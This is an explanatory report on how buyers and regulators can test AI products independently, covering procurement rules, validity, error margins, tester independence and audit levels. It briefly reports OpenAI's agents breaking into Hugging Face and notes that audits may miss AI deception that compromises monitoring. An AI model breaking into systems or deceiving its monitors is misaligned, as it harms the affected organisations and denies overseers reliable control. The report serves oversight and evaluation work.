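The White House budget office issued rules for buying AI in April 2025. GAO reports that they encourage agencies to test a product before awarding a contract and to keep testing it afterwards. Independent evaluations should use held-out test data that the vendor cannot access and that are as close as possible to what the system will meet in the buyer's own work. The rules exempt national security systems, so they do not bind a targeting system like Maven, but they could still serve as a model for testing one.

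The Pentagon published a guidebook in 2025 on testing AI-enabled systems during development. It treats testing as a process that continues throughout a system's life and covers the model, the equipment around it and the people who use it. The guidebook gives programme managers good questions to ask, but as guidance it does not by itself oblige vendors to answer them, so the buyer has to require the answers in the contract.

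Four tools are particularly useful:

Testing several vendors on the same hidden images before awarding a contract costs little compared with choosing the wrong vendor. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, runs the same tests on leading models over time, partly to see whether a new version justifies its higher price.

A buyer should measure how well human analysts do the same task, because Maven's 60% would have been hard to interpret without the analysts' 84%. The buyer should also time the analysts, record their false alarms, and then test people and software together.

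Buyers need the right to test a model again because vendors update it and the conditions it is used in change. According to Probasco, Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Maven, said, "You don't buy AI like you buy ammunition." The contract can require a new test after each update and set a score below which the vendor must fix the model or lose payment. With 400 independent test images for each version, a buyer would detect a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% about nine times in ten.

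A buyer that owns its labelled images and the system's outputs can test a competitor's model on them. FEMA had not secured enough rights to share its damage assessments with other agencies. Maven's managers held a two-day meeting on data rights and still wanted more training in writing the contract clauses.

Britain's defence ministry published a directive on AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI and to assess ethical risks throughout a system's life. Much of its advice on testing resembles the American guidance. The main difference is that British projects must follow the directive, while the Pentagon's guidebook is advisory and its board can waive internal rules. British systems are not necessarily better tested, though, because someone still has to check that projects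 comply.

### The office for Responsible AI

In the Pentagon, part of that work falls to the CDAO's Responsible AI Division, which is supposed to build trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring. GAO's October report found the division short-staffed, with three of its ten authorised posts filled by February 2026, a figure also reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the other seven while the CDAO was being reorganised. The Pentagon had cut its operational test office the year before, so two offices with testing expertise were short-staffed as AI use grew.

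The armed services and agencies are responsible for their own AI. The division gives them guidance and tools but does not test every system itself, so having 70% of its posts empty does not mean that 70% of testing has stopped. The shortage does show in the division's own work. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were unfinished.

A council that coordinates this work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that, during the gap, officials from four parts of the department ran into problems that collaboration could have helped solve. The council has resumed meeting, but it has no charter that sets how often it must meet.

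GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI system each. Seven said they would monitor the system's outputs continuously after deployment, and three did not know whether they would. Six had identified operational risks and four had not. Nine had set up, or begun to set up, oversight bodies in their guidance. The Marine Corps said the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, where some of the most sensitive systems run.

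Ten systems are a small share of the 378 that the department had reported by February, and GAO warns against generalising from them. The survey found that some officials did not know whether anyone would watch for a system's mistakes once it was in use. It ended in August 2025, five months before the new strategy, so it cannot show whether the push for speed weakened oversight. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage, but both were still open in late October.

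## What an independent measurement must establish

A right to test a product helps a buyer only if the buyer knows what the test has to show. The commercial and military cases suggest seven points, and a result can be accurate and still mislead people if one of them is missing:

1. The system tested is the one on sale. The preview of OpenAI's o3 solved 25% of FrontierMath and the released model about 10%, while Meta's second-placed Llama 4 was a version nobody could download.
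2. The test measures the ability claimed. Maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.
3. The party making the claim neither chose the tasks nor saw them beforehand. Google's staff picked the still frames and hints for the Gemini film.
4. The tester made a serious effort to get good performance and reports what it did. GPT-5 solved 29% of FrontierMath in one run, but 46% at least once in 32 runs.
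5. The result is a rate with a margin of error. Devin succeeded at two early tasks for Answer.AI, but at only 3 of 20 overall.
6. There is a baseline. Army analysts scored 84% where Project Maven scored 60%.
7. The test covers the conditions of use. In Alaska, AeroVironment's drone hit a target with GPS but never without it, and the UK institute's Zero Energy network had no human defenders.

Not every claim needs all seven. Who chose the problem matters for a claim about how often the model succeeds, but not for one of OpenAI's Lean proofs.

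### Construct validity

A test has *construct validity* if it measures the ability its score is supposed to represent. The term comes from psychology, where a construct is something nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. A written driving test is a good measure of whether someone knows the traffic rules, but it has poor construct validity as a test of driving.

In *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, Anka Reuel discusses Anthropic's launch table for Claude Opus 4.5, which gave a score of 87% on GPQA as evidence of "graduate level reasoning". GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and its creators intended it for research on how people can supervise AI. Reuel doubts that it measures graduate-level reasoning well, because it covers only three subjects and a model may not need to reason to pick the right option.

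She points out that readers could use the same 87% to support very different claims. One might conclude that Claude can write a research paper, and another that it can help with high-school homework, a claim that needs much less evidence.

Reuel distinguishes four kinds of validity. The table applies them to GPQA.

| Kind of validity | What the tester must show | What this would mean for "graduate level reasoning" |
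|---|---|---|
| Content | The tasks cover the relevant cases | The test includes subjects such as law, history and engineering |
| Criterion | The score agrees with an accepted standard or predicts real results | Models with higher scores also do better on graduate research projects |
| Construct | The tasks depend on the ability in question | A model cannot get the answers by recalling facts or ruling out weak options |
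| External | The result holds in other settings | The model does as well when nobody supplies a list of possible answers |

Her criticism is of the label attached to the score. Epoch AI's own GPQA results were close to the developers', so a buyer can trust the 87% and still reject the label. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so a model that scores 87% clearly knows a lot of science.

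The best remedy is usually to compare the score with the result people care about. METR did this when it asked maintainers whether they would accept fixes that had passed a benchmark. The Army did it in 1985, when it judged the Sergeant York gun by the losses of the troops the gun was protecting.

### Margins of error and effort

Reuel also found that almost no benchmarks separate real differences between models from random noise. Testers often run a model many times to fix this, but that removes only part of the uncertainty.

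Suppose a test has 50 questions and a model answers each one 20 times. It gets 25 of them right every time and the other 25 wrong every time, for a score of 50%. Treating the 1,000 answers as independent gives a 95% margin of about ±3 percentage points (1.96 × 0.5/√1,000). But the answers cover only 50 questions. If those are a sample of the many that customers might ask, the margin is about ±14 points (1.96 × 0.5/√50), and the tester can reduce it by adding questions but not by repeating the same ones.

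NIST recommends a method that deals with this in its report AI 800-3. It calls the expected score on the wider set of similar questions "generalized accuracy", and estimates it with a generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version, the probability p that a model answers a question correctly follows

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d,

where a is the model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. A program estimates the abilities and difficulties together from all the answers, then uses the spread of difficulties to calculate how much the score would change with different questions. NIST tried the method on 22 models and three benchmarks, including GPQA, and found that it often gave more precise margins than existing techniques. It depends on the questions being a fair sample of the wider set, which no statistical method can guarantee.

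Effort is harder to quantify. In its guidelines for testing dangerous abilities, METR (2024) recommends giving the model at least basic extra training in following instructions and using tools. It also recommends the best available scaffold, which should let the model reason in writing, use a command line and keep track of long tasks. METR called its recommendations informed guesses and expected AI companies to have much better agents than its own. The specific tools are out of date, but testers can still report what tools, budget and number of attempts a model had, so that others can judge whether more effort would have changed the result.

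### Who pays, grants access and publishes

A developer's own staff could check most of the seven points honestly, but everyone else would have to trust them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls an evaluation independent if the testers can choose methods, interpret results and report them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and access. The testers must also be able to repeat their tests and continue them over time.

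Designing a test is not enough to make a measurement independent. In 2025 Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing for an international test of AI agents, but there is no record that it ran the models. Among the 12 African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues studied, those that designed their own tests but did not control the infrastructure were at most partially independent.

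Money is the most familiar threat to a tester's independence, because a tester who depends on a company's fees has a reason to please it. METR takes no funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free access to their models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded in January 2026 to promote AI audits, refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives but accepts free credits from several of the companies. Free credits create less of a conflict than a salary does, but a company can withdraw them.

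Testers who refuse company money depend on donors. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the companies pay into a common fund instead. AVERI's director, Miles Brundage, has suggested a rule that "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Either arrangement would make it harder for one company to punish a critical tester, although the companies together could still cut the budget.

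A developer that controls a tester's access can influence which questions the tester can investigate. In August 2026, three researchers published an investigation of how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. They spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the agents' messages from about 1,300 transcripts. The scope they had agreed with the company excluded the question of how the behaviour had arisen in training, which may be the most important one for preventing a repeat.

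*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends settling access rights in a contract before work begins. Otherwise a developer could restrict access halfway through or stop testers from following up a worrying result. The contract also has to protect the developer's secrets, for instance by requiring testers to use company computers that log their activity. But a developer with too much control over the testers' notes could undermine the independence of the assessment it is paying for.

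SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, has a workable rule for publication. Developers see its reports in advance and can identify confidential business information for removal, but SecureBio controls the analysis and the wording. It also refuses funding that depends on the results.

The right to withdraw a result matters as much as the right to publish one. Arena lets developers withdraw unreleased models, so its published ratings can be a favourable selection even if each one is an accurate count of votes.

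### Standards for testers and auditors

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside testing organisations, turned some of these ideas into a standard called AEF-1 in 2025. As Adan and colleagues describe it, testers must at least be able to put any question to the model, and ideally have access to its internal workings. They need enough computing power to explore unexpected results and enough time to be thorough. They must also control the scope, methods and presentation of the evaluation, and describe their methods openly. A tester could meet all these conditions and still choose a benchmark with poor construct validity.

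NIST's draft guidance AI 800-2, released in January 2026, deals more directly with the quality of a test. It covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, run the test, and analyze and report the results. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff but hopes it will also help people who buy AI. The guidance is voluntary and covers only automated benchmarks, which NIST says cannot meet every objective. For example, it would help a buyer compare two coding models, but not find out whether soldiers can use a drone under jamming.

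*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader check, in which auditors would examine a company's safety and security practices as well as its models. Four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit deserves. Unlike technology readiness levels, which grade the technology, they grade how thoroughly somebody has checked a claim.

| Level | Time | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
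|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an online connection, plus some internal documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, test logs, decision records and staff | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
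| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for claims about what a product can do. At AAL-1, auditors mostly accept what the company says about its systems, while at AAL-2 they repeat a sample of the company's tests, look for selective reporting, and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. An AAL-2 audit could have caught both the change in o3 and the substitution of Llama 4.

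Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all developers of leading models and, soon, AAL-2 for the most advanced. They consider AAL-3 very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible. Their cost figures are loose estimates, and several of the group work for organisations that would benefit from more auditing. The levels are still useful to a sceptical reader because each one comes with a list of what an auditor could miss.

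### What companies and governments require today

Few developers promise to let outsiders check their results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) rated the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest (50%) and OpenAI second (25%) for letting third parties repeat tests of a model's abilities. Both policies left that decision to the company. All 12 scored zero for promising not to interfere with outsiders' findings.

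The ratings cover written commitments, and a company may do better in practice. The UK institute included OpenAI's models in its Zero Energy test and published the results. But without a written commitment, OpenAI is free to refuse the next test.

Most governments don't require outside checks either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 countries and the European Union, leaving out the United States and China. It found 136 provisions on AI testing in laws, draft laws, guidance and strategies. Of these, 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow for an independent third party, with some offering a choice. Only six are in binding law. Most provisions that call for safety testing don't define what counts as a pass.

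Self-assessment is sometimes a reasonable choice because it is fast and the developer knows its system best. For a program that suggests film titles, an outside audit would probably cost more than the errors it prevented. The survey's finding is more worrying for powerful general-purpose models, because a weakness in one can affect every product that uses it.

### Objections to outside testing

Outside testers may get worse results from a model than the company that built it. The best remedy is to let the developer set up the system beforehand and then exclude the developer from the test, as Epoch AI did with the AI co-mathematician. Even then, no tester can prove that no one could get better results. This matters little to customers, who need to know what the product will do when they use it, but it matters a great deal when the question is whether a model is dangerous, because people then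 need to know the most it could do.

Developers can make the same error. A low score on a dangerous ability can let a company release a model with fewer safeguards, so weak elicitation may benefit the company. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, success on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind raised a model's score on a test of AI research from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it recalculated the result to allow several attempts. On part of another research benchmark, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for a version of Claude Sonnet that had scored 0.51 in METR's testing, though Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. These examples involve old models and don't show that any company meant to mislead, but they do mean that a developer's claim that its model lacks an ability needs as much checking as a claim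 that it has one.

Another objection is that fixed tests go stale as models improve or learn the questions. Testers can replace some of the questions each time. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to keep 65% of the questions the same, so that models can be compared over time, and replace the rest. The researchers publish none of the questions. Their company, Forum AI, builds such evaluations, but the idea is sound, and comparing scores on old and new questions also provides a check for contamination. With 400 questions, 260 would be old and 140 new. If the two groups were equally hard and a model scored around 80%, scoring more than about 8 percentage points higher on the old questions would be a sign that it had learned them.

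Keeping questions off the internet does not keep them from the developer. A tester who uses a company's ordinary online service sends it every question in readable form. In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a "double-blind" test designed to prevent this. MINT Research describes how AVERI tested a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite:

1. Google and AVERI approved the code that would run. Each could hide trade secrets in its own code, but the hidden parts could use only functions that had no way of sending data out.
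2. The model and the questions went in encrypted form into a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents the computer's owner cannot read.
3. The hardware produced a signed report confirming that the approved code was running.
4. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers.

AVERI's questions came from an unused reserve held by the benchmarking organisation MLCommons. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second test with its own unreleased questions. The method adds less than 5% computing overhead, and most of the effort goes into legal agreements and code review.

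The pilot fell short of its design in two ways. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services signed the report meant to reassure AVERI. The pilot also used a model that fit on a single chip, unlike the largest models. A secure enclave also can't help when models have almost completely solved a test. Testers then have to write harder questions, which makes the new scores incomparable with the old ones.

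Legal rules partly address the objection that access depends on goodwill. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that the EU's Code of Practice says developers of models with systemic risk should give outside evaluators free access. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, supports draft EU rules under which the European Commission's evaluators could get every level of access that a company gives its own employees. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission annual independent audits from 2028. Those audits will check whether a company complies with its safety obligations, not whether its product works as advertised.

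For products on sale, a large buyer has a simpler remedy, because it can refuse to buy what it cannot test. Most of the world has no good remedy for unreleased models. The UK institute has probably tested more of them than any other public body, yet Schwab and colleagues note that it has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit. Of the 11 jurisdictions they found with a body for evaluating AI, only the EU has one that can act on its findings.

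Organizations sometimes have good reasons not to publish evidence. Anthropic withheld unpatched software flaws, and the Pentagon kept the results of its counter-drone trial from the press. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary and giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. A summary can usually include the method, the number of trials and the main conclusion without helping an attacker. But AVERI's pilot produced no public score. When even the conclusion must stay secret, the public has to rely on the tester's word.

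Finally, testing takes time and money. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, supports third-party assessments "where appropriate", which allows developers to skip them when a launch is urgent. Evaluators can reduce delays by preparing questions in advance and doing some of the work during development. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants outsiders to examine versions of a model during training so that the assessment does not delay the release.

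Deep audits are still too slow to keep up with model releases. Even the lightest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe takes several weeks, and by the time it ends, customers might be using a different model. Testers can repeat a short automated test on each new version, but it will miss problems that only a long audit could find.

### A worked example: software for building permits

Suppose a city receives 20,000 building permit applications a year, a quarter of them with missing or contradictory documents. A vendor offers software for $60,000 a year that "checks applications with 95% accuracy".

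The 95% figure comes from 200 applications, 180 complete and 20 incomplete. The software correctly passed 178 of the complete ones and flagged 12 of the incomplete ones, so it was right about 190 of the 200. A program that passed every application would have been right about 180, or 90%.

The city decides to run its own test. It pays its own testers, and the vendor agrees that the city may publish the results.

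| What the city must establish | What the vendor's test left open | What the city does and finds |
|---|---|---|
| The system is the one on sale | The vendor tested a version with a larger, more expensive AI model | Tests the version named in the contract |
| The test measures the ability claimed | Most of the 95% came from passing complete applications | Counts incomplete applications caught and complete ones wrongly flagged |
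| The vendor did not choose or see the tasks | The vendor had used the same customer's forms during development | Draws 400 of last year's applications at random; two senior inspectors find that 100 are incomplete |
| The tester made a serious effort | The vendor ran the software five times per application and took the majority answer | Lets the vendor set up the software on 50 other applications, then runs it once on each of the 400, as in daily use |
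| The rate and its margin | 12 of 20 caught, so the true rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81% | 70 of 100 caught (60% to 79%); 15 of 300 wrongly flagged (3% to 8%) |
| The baseline | None | Clerks catch 82 of the same 100 and wrongly flag 12 of the 300 |
| The conditions of use | No scanned paper forms | The software catches 5 of 14 incomplete scans and 65 of the other 86 incomplete applications |

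The software scored 89% (355 of 400) by the vendor's measure. The vendor had accurately reported the 95% from its own test, but the city could not tell from that figure how many incomplete applications the software would miss.

On its own, the software would miss about 1,500 of the 5,000 incomplete applications each year, compared with about 900 for the clerks. The difference is probably not due to chance. The clerks caught 20 applications that the software missed, and the software caught 8 that the clerks missed. If both were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time.

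Those eight applications are also the best argument for buying the software. If the clerks continue to read everything and the software is used as a second check, together they will catch about 90% of incomplete applications, or 400 more a year than the clerks alone. Each extra one caught would cost $150. Eight out of 100 is a small count, so the true cost of each could be from about $80 to $340. The software would also wrongly flag about 750 complete applications a year. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 63 hours, or roughly $3,000 of staff time at $50 an hour.

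If an undetected incomplete application costs the city $400 in repeated inspections, the software is worth buying even at the high end of that range. Its poor result on scanned forms does little harm while clerks also read them, but 14 scans are too few to justify letting the software handle scanned forms alone. The test takes about 300 hours of staff time, or $15,000, a quarter of one year's licence fee. The city can reuse the same 400 applications when the vendor changes the model, as long as the vendor has never seen them.
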